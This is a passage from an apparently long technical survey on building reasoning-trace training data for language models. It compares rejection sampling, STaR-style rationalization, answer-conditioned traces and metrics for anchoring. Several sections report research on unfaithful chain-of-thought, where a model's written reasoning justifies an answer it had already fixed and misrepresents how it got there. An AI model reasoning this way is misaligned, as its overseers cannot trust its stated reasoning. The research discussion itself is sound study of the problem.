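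Rejection sampling takes much more compute on hard problems, because most of the teacher's traces reach wrong answers and are discarded. Answer-conditioned generation takes about the same compute on any problem, but its traces come from a different distribution than those the teacher writes without the answer. They may be post-hoc rationalizations, which justify the given answer without the teacher having worked it out.

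### Attempting the problem unaided

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Like an Economist*, used the simplest form of rejection sampling. They gave QwQ-32B 1,800 questions on economics and game theory and kept its traces for the 868 questions where its answer matched the stored one. They had deliberately taken more questions from the categories in which models made the most errors, but the filter removed every question QwQ-32B got wrong, more than half of the set.

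A developer can recover some of those questions by sampling more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the developer needs 1/p attempts on average for each trace kept.

| Success rate per attempt | Average attempts per kept trace | Chance of a success in 64 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | Almost 100% | 5 |
| 10% | 10 | 99.9% | 29 |
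| 1% | 100 | 47% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 6% | 2,995 |

The mathematics traces in R1's large SFT set averaged about 6,000 tokens. At that length, a developer must generate about 600,000 tokens to keep one trace for a problem with a 1% success rate, and discards nearly all of them.

The filter also skews the data towards easy problems. With 64 attempts each, a problem that the teacher solves 90% of the time yields about 58 correct traces, while one that it solves 1% of the time yields 0.64 on average. Developers can limit the number of traces per problem, as Mistral did for Magistral Small, but this doesn't help with problems that have no correct trace. *DART-Math* (2024) found that in a synthetic dataset built from the MATH training problems, the share of problems at the hardest of the five levels was 51.1% lower than in the original. The skew was weaker for GSM8K, where most problems are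 easy enough to solve in a few attempts.

Extra sampling can also fail because the model keeps returning to the same wrong solution, so more attempts mostly reproduce the error. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) found problems where this happened in repeated attempts by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The paper also objects that rejection sampling discards failed attempts, which contain information about where the model's reasoning goes wrong.

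### Spending the attempts where they are needed

Sampling a fixed number of attempts per problem wastes compute on easy problems and stops too soon on hard ones. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) instead samples in rounds and carries forward only the problems that have no correct trace yet. In its example, the first round allows 2 attempts, the second 10 and the third 100. A problem with a 50% success rate per attempt then takes about 4.5 attempts on average, and one with a 1% success rate takes about 100. The harder problem still has a 32% chance of ending with no correct trace.

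Another approach is to reuse the good part of a failed attempt. In *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026), the teacher first makes one attempt, always choosing the most probable next token. If the answer is wrong, the method splits the attempt into steps and selects one. It keeps the text before that step, samples several different versions of the step, and completes the solution from each.

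This method costs 39% more per problem attempted than ordinary repeated sampling, but it finds a correct trace for 37% more problems and 45% more correct traces per solved problem. It therefore produces nearly twice as many correct traces, at an estimated 30% lower cost per trace. The method still checks only the final answer, and the paper acknowledges that this doesn't show that every step is valid. Its traces are also not independent samples of what the teacher would ordinarily write.

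Both methods need the teacher to reach the answer eventually. If it never does, the developer can find a stronger teacher, drop the problem or reveal the answer.

### STaR: the answer as a hint

Answer-conditioned generation for training language models goes back to Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*. The name stands for "Self-Taught Reasoner", because the model being trained also writes its own traces. The method repeats the following loop:

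1. Show the model a few worked examples, then have it write a rationale (a short reasoning trace) and an answer for each training question.
2. Keep the rationales that lead to correct answers.
3. For each question the model got wrong, put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and ask for a new rationale. Keep it if it ends in that answer.
4. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on all the rationales kept, with the hints removed from the prompts.
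5. Start again with the fine-tuned model, until accuracy stops improving.

Zelikman and colleagues call the retry with a hint "rationalization". One of their examples asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the prompt marks "grocery cart" as correct among five options. The model then writes a rationale saying that the answer should be a place where people put groceries before checking out. The training example leaves out the mark, so the model learns to write this rationale as if it had worked out the answer itself.

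Without rationalization, the loop eventually stalls because the model gets no training signal from the questions it can't solve. The researchers tested the loop with and without rationalization on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The table shows percent accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
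|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5 | 10.7 |

These scores are now outdated, but they show that most of the gain came from ordinary rejection sampling. Rationalization added 3.7 points on CommonsenseQA, or about 45 of the 1,221 evaluation questions. On GSM8K it added 0.6 points, or about 8 of 1,319 problems, and the run with rationalization had ten extra rounds of the loop.

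Rationalization contributed little on GSM8K because it supplied traces for only 0.5% of the training problems. GPT-J usually failed to write a calculation that ended in the right number, even when the prompt contained that number. A modern teacher model would rarely end on the wrong number, since it can copy the answer from the prompt.

The hint helped more with the addition of long numbers. One round of training raised accuracy on two-digit sums from less than 1% to 32%. The model then learned to add numbers of several lengths at once, whereas without the hint it had to master each length before making progress on the next.

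Zelikman and colleagues also tried to solve more problems by sampling at higher temperatures instead of giving hints. This consistently led to worse models than STaR without rationalization, because it produced more correct answers from incorrect reasoning. In the addition task, the model's written steps eventually became meaningless. So sampling more without hints is not necessarily safer than giving a hint, at least when the model is weak and only the answers are checked.

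STaR is still a standard baseline. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) uses it as one and accepts a rationalized trace only if the trace reaches the correct answer, contains some reasoning and has complete formatting. As in the original STaR, the training prompt omits the hint.

### Showing the answer only for hard problems

Current pipelines often combine the two routes, using unaided traces where they can get them and revealing the answer for the rest. Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *RETOOLSQL*, did this for a model that turns questions in ordinary language into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. They started from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters and prepared the cold start as follows:

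1. They had the model attempt each training question 16 times and picked out the questions on which every attempt failed.
2. For these, they put the reference query in the prompt and asked for step-by-step reasoning that arrives at the correct query. They generated one trace with the most probable tokens and sampled eight more.
3. They ran the final query from each trace on the database and kept the trace only if the result matched that of the reference query.
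4. For easier questions, they kept the model's own correct traces, written without the reference query.
5. They removed any trace in which the reasoning gave away that the model had seen the reference query.

The model then trained with GRPO, during which it could run trial queries and look up values in the database. The table shows results on 1,534 questions from BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark. These questions are about databases that do not appear in the reinforcement learning data.

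| Training | Accuracy of a single answer (%) | Pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.19 | 76.9 |
| SFT only | 72.69 | 81.29 |
| RL only | 73.66 | 77.2 |
| SFT, then RL | 74.32 | 81.94 |

SFT raised pass@16 by 4.4 points, or about 67 questions, while reinforcement learning alone hardly changed it. This is consistent with the traces for hard questions teaching the model to write queries it had not found by itself. Since the test databases were new, the model can't have gained these points by memorizing reference queries. But the cold start improved final single-answer accuracy by only 0.66 points over reinforcement learning alone, a difference of about ten questions that could easily be chance.

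Running the query is a strict test when the model has worked it out unaided, but a much weaker one when the prompt includes the reference query, because a copied query passes regardless of the reasoning before it. The leak filter catches traces that openly refer to the reference query, but it can miss traces that the query influenced at every step without being mentioned.

Ma, Weng and colleagues (2026) had a different reason for using hints in *PhysFieldBench*, as their teacher was often wrong. Their benchmark shows a model images of physical quantities that vary over space and time, such as the flow of air around a car, and asks multiple-choice questions about the underlying physics. The teacher, Qwen3.6-Plus, scored 25.9 without any training on the benchmark, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. The researchers prioritized traces in which it reached the correct answer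 on its own. Where there were too few, they told it the correct option and asked for the reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash then rewrote the traces into a fixed structure, with visual observations first, then a physical interpretation, then an answer.

This produced 1,012 traces, which they used to train Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking before reinforcement learning. On six kinds of task that the training data did not cover, the student scored 22.3 after supervised fine-tuning and 33.3 after reinforcement learning. A model trained only on final answers, with 4,500 examples, scored 16.2 on the same tasks. On the kinds of task it had trained on, it scored 58.2, compared with 45.4 for the model trained with traces and reinforcement learning.

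The traces may therefore have helped the student to generalize, although the two models also differed in how much data they were trained on and whether they were trained with reinforcement learning. Ma and colleagues trained on aided and unaided traces together, so the contribution of each kind can't be determined from the scores. They concede that keeping only correct answers may favour questions that are easy for the teacher, and that a correct answer does not guarantee valid reasoning.

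Developers also use answers to change the style of a trace. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), describes methods in which the student rewrites a solution in its own words, using the reference answer as a guide. *TraceForge* (2026) keeps a strong teacher's answer but generates new reasoning for it in the style of the student's model family. The aim is to produce a useful training example rather than to reconstruct how the teacher reached its answer. Other methods, such as HEAL, use hints to repair a teacher's failed attempts.

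### Why the two routes produce different traces

Let Q be a question, A its correct answer and R a reasoning trace. An unaided teacher writes a trace with probability P(R|Q) and then gives the correct answer with probability P(A|Q,R). Rejection sampling keeps the trace only if the answer is correct, so by Bayes' rule the kept traces follow the distribution

$$P(R \mid Q, A) = \frac{P(R \mid Q)\,P(A \mid Q, R)}{P(A \mid Q)}$$

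The denominator is the teacher's overall success rate, p. A trace therefore becomes common in the training data only if the teacher is reasonably likely to write it from the question alone and the trace often leads to the correct answer.

Suppose a teacher responds to a four-option question in three ways:

| Kind of trace | How often the teacher writes it | How often it leads to the correct answer | Share of kept traces |
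|---|---|---|---|
| Sound derivation | 2% | 90% | 47% |
| Guess presented as reasoning | 8% | 25% | 53% |
| Common mistake | 90% | 0% | 0% |

The overall success rate is 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.25, or 3.8%, so it takes about 26 attempts to get each kept trace. Filtering raises the share of sound derivations from 2% to 47%, but the other 53% of kept traces are lucky guesses. Rejection sampling therefore does not guarantee sound reasoning, even though the teacher never saw the answer.

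A teacher with the answer in its prompt samples the reasoning trace R from a different distribution, q(R|Q,A), which is what the network predicts after reading the question Q, the answer A and an instruction. The network does not compute q by applying Bayes' rule to its behaviour without the answer, so q need not match the posterior that the rule would give. For example, a teacher asked to explain a given answer may write in the style of a textbook solution, which goes straight to the result and leaves out the false starts of someone still looking for it.

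A fourth kind of trace asserts the correct option at once and then lists facts that agree with it. On a hard question, the unaided teacher might write such a trace once in 100,000 attempts. Even if these traces always ended in the correct answer, they would make up only about 0.03% of those that rejection sampling keeps. A teacher that has seen the answer might write this way half the time. Checking the final answer afterwards does not remove the difference, because nearly all of that teacher's traces pass.

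In principle, a developer could correct for the difference by giving each answer-conditioned trace a weight proportional to

$$w(R) = \frac{P(R \mid Q)\,P(A \mid Q, R)}{q(R \mid Q, A)}$$

This is importance sampling, which PEAR also uses during SFT. It works poorly for long traces because the probabilities multiply over thousands of tokens. If the log weights of two 6,000-token traces differ by an average of 0.01 per token, one trace gets about 10^26 times the weight of the other, and a single trace may dominate the whole set. Zelikman and colleagues describe rationalization as sampling from a substitute for the distribution they want, but STaR weights all the traces it keeps equally.

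Giving a teacher the answer changes the distribution of its traces but doesn't necessarily make them worse. In the example above, an aided teacher would produce better data than rejection sampling if more than 47% of its traces were sound derivations. Having the answer can help a teacher detect a mistake and keep looking, or work backwards from the answer to what it requires, but researchers have to test whether it does in each case.

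### Variational methods

Some researchers treat the trace as a latent variable, meaning one that the training data do not contain and the method has to infer. The standard tool is variational inference, which replaces a distribution that is hard to sample from with an easier one and measures the cost of the substitution. Here the hard distribution is P(R|Q,A) and the easy one is q(R|Q,A). For any choice of q,

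$$\log P(A \mid Q) \ge \mathbb{E}_{R \sim q}\left[\log P(A \mid Q, R)\right] - D_{\text{KL}}\left(q(R \mid Q, A) \,\|\, P(R \mid Q)\right)$$

The first term on the right favours traces that lead the model to the answer when the answer is not in its prompt. The second penalizes traces that the model would be unlikely to write from the question alone. Ordinary answer-conditioned SFT has no such penalty. The two sides differ by exactly the KL divergence from q(R|Q,A) to P(R|Q,A), so the bound is tight only when the aided teacher samples from the same distribution as rejection sampling.

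*RAVR* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) builds a reinforcement learning method on this bound. A single model writes traces both with and without the answer in its prompt. When given the answer, it is told to write a first-person monologue that sounds like a first encounter with the problem and never hints at the answer. The method rewards a trace written with the answer only if it makes the reference answer more probable than the model's unaided traces do on average. The KL term, which is weighted more heavily when the reward is higher, pulls the aided and unaided distributions together. The model also continues to train on unaided attempts.

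The researchers first tested whether hints help. They chose 50 questions that Qwen3-1.7B had failed in all of 8 attempts, and showed it the answers. For more than half of them, GPT-5 judged the new reasoning to be logically coherent and free of any sign that the model had seen the answer. In one case, the model had originally picked hydroelectric power as the most reliable renewable source after hardly considering geothermal. When shown the answer, it compared the two and noted that hydroelectric output varies with location and season. That is a better argument, but explaining a known answer coherently is easier than deriving it, and the test does not show that the model could have used the same reasoning to choose between the options.

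Lin and colleagues also prove that conditioning on the answer raises the average chance that a trace leads to it. If that average is μ for traces written without the answer, it rises by the variance of that chance divided by μ. In the four-option example, it would go from 3.8% to 56%. However, the proof applies to the distribution given by Bayes' rule and assumes that a prompted model samples from it. It also defines a good trace as one that makes the correct answer likely, so a trace that merely asserts the answer would rate very highly.

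After training on a general question set, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 44.75 over six benchmarks with RAVR and 43.46 with GRPO. After training on mathematics data, it averaged 45.02 with RAVR and 43.32 with GRPO. Much of the first difference came from the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, where RAVR scored 40.91 and GRPO scored 34.97. On the two general benchmarks, RAVR with 8 attempts per question matched or beat GRPO with 24, which is good evidence that hints can reduce the number of attempts needed. However, these results all come from one small model, and the gains on most benchmarks are small.

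Some of the RAVR ablations are also relevant to answer-conditioned SFT. Training often became unstable when the prompt did not ask for a first-person monologue, probably because the style of the traces written with the answer then differed too much from the model's usual reasoning. Removing the attempts made without the answer also hurt performance, especially in mathematics. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) explains that a model trained only on reasoning written with the answer in view gets too little practice reasoning from the question alone, as it must in use.

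*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) gives q its own parameters, so that a separate model learns to write traces from a question and an answer hint. In Wang and colleagues' method, the model writes each trace from the question alone, and the reward depends on how much the trace raises the probability of the reference answer compared with no trace. This gives a graded signal even when no attempt reaches the answer, whereas rejection sampling would keep nothing. But the model still has to come across a helpful trace without seeing the answer.

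### Why the strongest model may not be the best teacher

A stronger teacher solves more problems unaided, so it needs fewer hints and rejection sampling takes fewer attempts, but its traces may still suit a particular student poorly. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) distinguishes correct traces, which end in the right answer, from reachable ones, in which the student could plausibly write every step. A difference in style between teacher and student makes exposure bias worse, because small deviations add up over a long trace until the student reaches situations its training never covered.

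In *From Weeks to Hours*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) found very large differences between teachers. They had six models answer the same 1,000 mathematics questions, fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set of traces, and measured each copy's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. The middle column gives the student's loss, before training, on the opening tokens of each teacher's reasoning. A higher loss means the text is less predictable to the student.

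| Teacher | Student's loss on opening tokens | Student's accuracy after SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 1.30 | 43.6 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 1.83 | 37.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.00 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 1.00 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1.35 | 14.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.77 | 14.5 |

The largest teacher produced the weakest student. Model family did not determine the ranking either, since the best and second-worst teachers are both Qwen models, like the student. Part of the difference may come from the 16,384-token limit the researchers set on each trace, because a teacher that often exceeds it would leave its student with unfinished examples.

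The loss on the opening tokens has a rank correlation close to zero with the student's accuracy, so it does not predict which teacher works best. Jin and colleagues therefore ask each teacher to explain in its own words what a problem requires, and measure the student's average loss on the first 100 tokens of the explanation. In their comparison, teachers whose explanations had a lower loss produced better students. The test takes little compute because it requires neither full traces nor any training of the student.

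They offer two reasons why it works better. First, some teachers begin a trace by restating the problem while others start solving it at once, so the opening tokens are not comparable. Second, a restatement mainly reflects the teacher's way of writing, whereas the early reasoning steps also contain ideas. If a developer picks the reasoning that is most predictable to the student, unfamiliar but valuable steps are discarded first. This fits what Kang and colleagues found, that short, familiar traces prepared models poorly for reinforcement learning. Still, a ranking of six teachers for one student is limited evidence for a general rule.

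The same problem arises when developers choose between individual traces. In one baseline from *Beyond the Answer*, a teacher answers each question under several prompts that request different styles of reasoning without revealing the answer. The baseline keeps the trace with the lowest average loss under the student model. This loss measures how probable the trace is given only the question, so it is similar to the penalty in the variational bound. Filtering by it can remove answer-conditioned traces that the student would never write, but a fluent trace can have a low loss and still contain mistakes.

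Answer-conditioned generation can avoid the mismatch in style between teacher and student, because a model given the answer can write its own training traces for problems it can't otherwise solve. STaR and the pipeline of Kakkar and colleagues both use it this way. The hint can still change how the model writes, though. A stronger teacher that solves the problem unaided has at least found the answer itself, even if its style is harder for the student to learn.

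## Rationales that fit an answer without supporting it

Post-hoc rationalization is reasoning written to justify a predetermined answer without deriving it. If the answer is correct, the trace passes an answer check, and every statement in it can be true.

### A sound trace and a rationalized one

An example problem is to find the area of a rectangular garden that has a perimeter of 26 metres and is 5 metres longer than it is wide.

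A sound trace might read: "Half the perimeter is 13, so the length and width add up to 13. They differ by 5, so the width is (13 − 5)/2 = 4 and the length is 9. The area is 36 square metres."

A rationalized trace might read: "The area is the length times the width, and the length is 5 more than the width. Sides of 4 and 9 fit this, so the area is 36 square metres."

Sides of 4 and 9 fit the condition, but so do sides of 5 and 10, which give an area of 50. The rationalized trace never uses the perimeter, so it gives no reason to choose 4 and 9. That choice came from the answer, because 4 and 9 are the only whole numbers that differ by 5 and multiply to 36. If the teacher had been given 50 as the answer, the same argument would have worked with 5 and 10. The sound trace can't be adapted to reach 50 without an arithmetic error.

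Several other faults look similar:

| Kind of trace | Example from the garden problem | Passes an answer check? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mistake | The teacher takes 13 − 5 = 8 as the width and gets an area of 104 | No |
| Lucky guess | A teacher without the answer tries 4 and 9, sees that they differ by 5 and stops | Yes |
| Open leak | "Since the answer is 36, the sides must be 4 and 9" | Yes |
| Unfaithful trace | The teacher copies 36 from a hint, then presents the sound derivation as the way it got there | Yes |
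| Post-hoc rationalization | The teacher knows the answer is 36 and picks sides to match, without using the perimeter | Yes |

A lucky guess and a rationalization can be identical word for word. Guesses reach the training data less often because most of them fail the answer check. An open leak is often also a rationalization, but it is easier to find because the text reveals it.

An unfaithful trace misrepresents what caused the answer, whether or not its steps are valid. Some researchers use "post-hoc" only for this kind of unfaithfulness. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), for example, in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, apply the term whenever a model's answer is fixed before the reasoning starts, even if the reasoning is sound.

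They showed that this happens without any hint. They gave yes-or-no questions to five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and trained a simple classifier to predict each final answer from the model's internal activations just before it began to reason. On questions about anachronisms and social behaviour, the classifier ranked a "yes" case above a "no" case at least 98% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On logic puzzles, where written reasoning generally helped the models most, it did so only 69% to 88% of the time.

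Cox and colleagues then pushed the activations towards the wrong answer while the models wrote. Some of the resulting traces contained an invented premise, for example that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others gave true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow, as the garden rationalization does.

Traces that a teacher writes without being given the answer can therefore be post-hoc too, at least on easy questions. This seems less likely on harder ones. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that models often had an answer from the start on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but that their answers formed gradually on graduate-level science questions. When *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped models after the first step of a trace, they could give the correct answer to fewer than 5% of the problems they eventually got right.

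Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that a model's answer often becomes fixed in a single step, well before the trace ends, and that the later steps do not change the answer's probability. Those steps may still be valid checks on the result.

### Working backward from the result

People often find a proof by starting from the result and looking for something that would imply it. A proof found this way is sound if every step follows from the ones before. Someone who knows that the garden's area is 36 can list the factor pairs, pick 4 and 9, and confirm that these sides differ by 5 and give a perimeter of 26. The argument is a complete solution if it adds that only one pair of sides can meet both conditions.

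*HEAL* (2026), which studied traces written with the answer as a hint, would classify such a trace as a "shortcut". Its definition covers traces that appear to work backward from the answer and traces that introduce the result without deriving it. This definition is too broad for a test of validity, but it makes more sense as a test of what a student can learn.

A valid trace can still be poor training data. For example, "8,051 is not prime, because 83 × 97 = 8,051" is a correct proof that takes one multiplication to check, but it doesn't show a student how to find the factors of the next number. A better trace would derive the factors by writing 8,051 as 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7). Even a dull trace that tries one prime after another shows a procedure the student can reuse.

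### What the student does not get to see

When a teacher model is given the answer, its rationale tends to leave out the dead ends and expressions of doubt that come with searching for it, which the student model will have to do itself.

*DemoPSD* (2026) describes a formal version of this problem from earlier work on self-distillation, in which one model acts as both teacher and student but only the teacher sees the reference answer y*. If x is the question and y_t is the next token, then

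$$I(y_t;\, y^* \mid x, y_{<t}) > 0$$

The left side is the mutual information between the next token and the answer, given the question and the text so far. When it is above zero, a student of any size can't match the teacher's probabilities exactly, because they depend on the answer, which the student isn't given. The inequality alone doesn't show how much harm this does.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how much less a model expresses doubt when it is given help. They chose 100 mathematics problems that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 had solved in 12.5% to 50% of its attempts. They had the model solve these again with different amounts of help and counted ten words that often express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

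| What the model saw besides the problem | Score | Average tokens | Doubt words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A correct solution without its reasoning trace | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response written earlier with the full solution in view | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| A correct solution with its full reasoning trace | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Doubt words became rarer even relative to length, falling from about 14 per thousand tokens without help to about 5 with the full solution and its reasoning trace. A finished solution without the trace changed the style very little. Because the effect depends heavily on the amount of help, results from teachers that see a whole trace may overstate the harm from showing only an answer.

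Kim and colleagues next fine-tuned the same model on 800 correct responses of each extreme kind:

| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Responses written without help | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Responses written with the full solution in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

All the training responses reached the right answer, so correct answers don't guarantee useful traces. The cause is less certain, because the aided responses were also about six times shorter, and a model trained on short responses may stop too soon on hard problems. The researchers tested the role of doubt directly by running GRPO with a penalty on the ten doubt words. Performance fell, though less than when they trained the model by self-distillation with the solution in view. This is good evidence that the doubts matter, but the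 penalty also shortened the responses.

Doubt is less useful on familiar problems. Kim and colleagues point to a chemistry dataset with only six main question types, on which self-distillation shortened the traces and gave better results than GRPO. In their own experiments with 128 or fewer mathematics problems, self-distillation also raised the training score quickly, but the model did worse on new problems.

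*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares matched traces written with and without the answer in view. The correct answer appeared within the first fifth of the reasoning in about 36% of traces written without the answer and 45% to 49% of those written with it. The traces written with the answer were shorter, but the model trained on them wrote longer traces at test time and scored worse, so premature stopping can't explain the lower score. The paper's explanation is that the model never learned to derive an unknown answer, so it kept writing without reaching a conclusion.

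Models that already favour an answer leave out alternatives even without a hint. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied Mistral-7B on everyday multiple-choice questions. When the model was confident before reasoning, its traces were shorter and gave fewer reasons for rejecting the other options. A teacher model that has been given the answer has even less need to consider those options.

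Showing the teacher a solution doesn't always hurt the student. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026), a teacher with a clean solution improved its student by 1.3 points more than the same teacher without one. On 90 problems from outside the training domain, the advantage was 0.8 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 2.8. The students wrote their own text and the teacher only scored it, so the students still practised reasoning without the answer. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of such methods, concludes that the risk depends on the kind of information and is greater the more that information presupposes the solution.

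How the teacher writes the trace also matters. *TraceForge* compared two generators that wrote reasoning for identical programming answers. The first often restated the answer instead of deriving it, and used numbered steps unlike anything in the traces of the student's model family. A student trained on its output scored 3.7% on the HumanEval+ programming benchmark. The second generator was trained to imitate that family's traces, and its student scored 59.2%. The exact size of the gap is unreliable, because each figure comes from one training run and the weaker student had reached 22% at an earlier checkpoint. The author also promotes a service built on the better generator. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that traces written to fit a known answer can vary greatly in quality.

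### Three measures of anchoring

In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how strongly a visible answer (A) shapes the trace (R) generated for a question (Q), an influence they call anchoring. Their questions came from LMArena, a site where people chat with models and compare the replies, so the answer is usually a whole written response instead of a number.

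**Lexical anchoring** measures how much of the response's distinctive vocabulary appears in the trace:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{lex}} = \frac{\sum_{w} \text{idf}(w)\,\min\left(\text{tf}_R(w),\, \text{tf}_A(w)\right)}{\sum_{w} \text{idf}(w)\,\text{tf}_A(w)}$$

The sum covers the content words of the response that don't appear in the question. tf(w) is the number of times a word w occurs, and idf(w) is a weight that is larger for rarer words. Suppose a response uses "trellis" twice, with a weight of 4, and "water" three times, with a weight of 1. A trace that uses "trellis" once and "water" three times scores (4 + 3)/(8 + 3), or 0.64.

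**Trajectory anchoring** measures how much the answer reduces the model's uncertainty about each next token of the trace:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t=1}^{|R|}\left[H\left(p(\cdot \mid Q, R_{<t})\right) - H\left(p(\cdot \mid Q, A, R_{<t})\right)\right]$$

H is the entropy of the next-token distribution. In the garden problem, a model about to name the shorter side might give 4 and 5 equal probability, an entropy of 0.69. If it is shown the answer, it might give 4 a probability of 99%, an entropy of 0.06. The gap at that token is 0.63. To save compute, the researchers measured the gap at only five points in each trace, from 10% to 90% of the way through.

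**Probabilistic anchoring** measures how much easier the response is to predict after reading the trace. Let ℓ(A | C) be the average log-probability per token of the response in context C. Then

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{prob}} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\ell(A \mid Q, R) - \ell(A \mid Q)}{-\ell(A \mid Q)}\right)$$

If the response averages 2 bits per token without the trace and 1.5 with it, the score is 0.25. Clipping sets negative scores to zero.

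This last metric is hard to interpret, because a valid trace should make its answer predictable too. The valid garden trace, which ends in 36, would score close to 1, and so would the rationalized one. A trace that doesn't lead to the answer would score near zero. The metric may also depend mostly on whether the trace states the answer, since *The Last Word Often Wins* found that models given a finished trace tend to read off the stated answer instead of following the steps.

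Lexical anchoring has a milder form of the same problem, since a good plan for a response about climbing plants will probably share words with it, such as "trellis". Trajectory anchoring comes closest to measuring what is intended, because it compares the same text with and without the answer provided. But even a sound derivation gets a positive score wherever the answer helps predict the next step.

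### Telling the teacher to hide the answer

An obvious remedy is to tell the teacher not to let the answer show. Peng and colleagues compared an ordinary answer-conditioned prompt with two that did so. One forbade any hint of the solution in the explanation, and a stronger version added that a leak would be "severely punished by the Almighty Ruler". They used Qwen3-4B-Thinking to write the traces and scored 5,000 per method.

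The scores below are rescaled so that 0 is the average for traces written without the answer and 50 is the median of the four methods. The last row is an alternative method the researchers proposed.

| Method | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Hide the answer, stronger wording | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
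| Skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

The stronger prompt made the traces look slightly less like the answer but depend on it slightly more. Word overlap fell from 41.9 to 40.5, while trajectory anchoring rose from 47.5 to 52.7. Before rescaling, the average entropy gap rose by about a tenth, from 0.315 to 0.347 per token.

Peng and colleagues hypothesize that the psychological theory of ironic processes explains this. People who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of it more, because they have to keep checking for the forbidden thought. A model told not to reveal an answer may likewise have to keep track of it. The researchers leave tests of the model's internal activations to later work.

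The evidence that these prompts fail to remove the answer's influence is much stronger than the evidence that they increase it. With Qwen3-8B, the stronger prompt raised trajectory anchoring only from 49.6 to 50.4. An earlier version of the study used a different entropy measure that also seemed to show suppression backfiring, but the effect was no longer robust after recalibration, and the researchers dropped the measure because it depended too much on length and formatting.

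### Planning the steps before writing them

The alternative that Peng and colleagues propose is Structural Skeleton-guided Reasoning (SSR), which gives the teacher something to follow other than the answer:

1. The teacher reads the question and the answer and writes a skeleton, usually of 6 to 12 steps. Each step has one of eight tags, such as planning, inference, evaluation or backtracking, and a short description that reveals no results. "Calculate the ratio" is acceptable, but "calculate 0.5" is not.
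2. The teacher then writes the full trace from the skeleton, with the question and answer still in view.

A skeleton for the garden problem might be to identify what the area requires of the sides, turn the perimeter into a second condition on them, combine the two conditions, and check the sides against both. A teacher that follows this skeleton has to use the perimeter, which the rationalized trace left out.

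The researchers also bound how much information about the answer can pass through the skeleton S. With eight tags, each tag can carry at most 3 bits, so for a skeleton of n steps

$$I(A; S \mid Q, n) \le 3n + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\epsilon_i$$

where ε_i limits what the description of step i reveals. This is little compared with a long chat response. But ten tags can carry up to 30 bits, and an AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which takes only 10. The bound therefore can't rule out a leak of a short answer. It also doesn't cover what enters the trace in the second stage, as the researchers acknowledge.

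SSR lowered trajectory anchoring from 47.5 to 33.3 and improved the other two scores. On Qwen3-8B, trajectory anchoring fell less, from 49.6 to 43.4. But the traces still depended heavily on the answer. When the researchers generated a new trace for the same question with a different answer, a measure of how much the wording changed was 0.81 for the ordinary prompt and 0.80 for SSR. For content words alone, it was 0.90 and 0.86. Some of that change is just variation between samples.

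The paper also places 54.8% of the SSR traces in a "Reason" zone, compared with 38.0% for the ordinary prompt. The zone's cutoff is a score of 50 on both trajectory and probabilistic anchoring. Because 50 is the median of the four methods, these figures compare the methods but don't show what share of the traces contains genuine reasoning.

Because models sometimes did not follow the skeleton format, the researchers also made a distilled version, SSR-D. They fine-tuned a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model to write skeletons and traces, then trained student models on its output.

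### What the judges found

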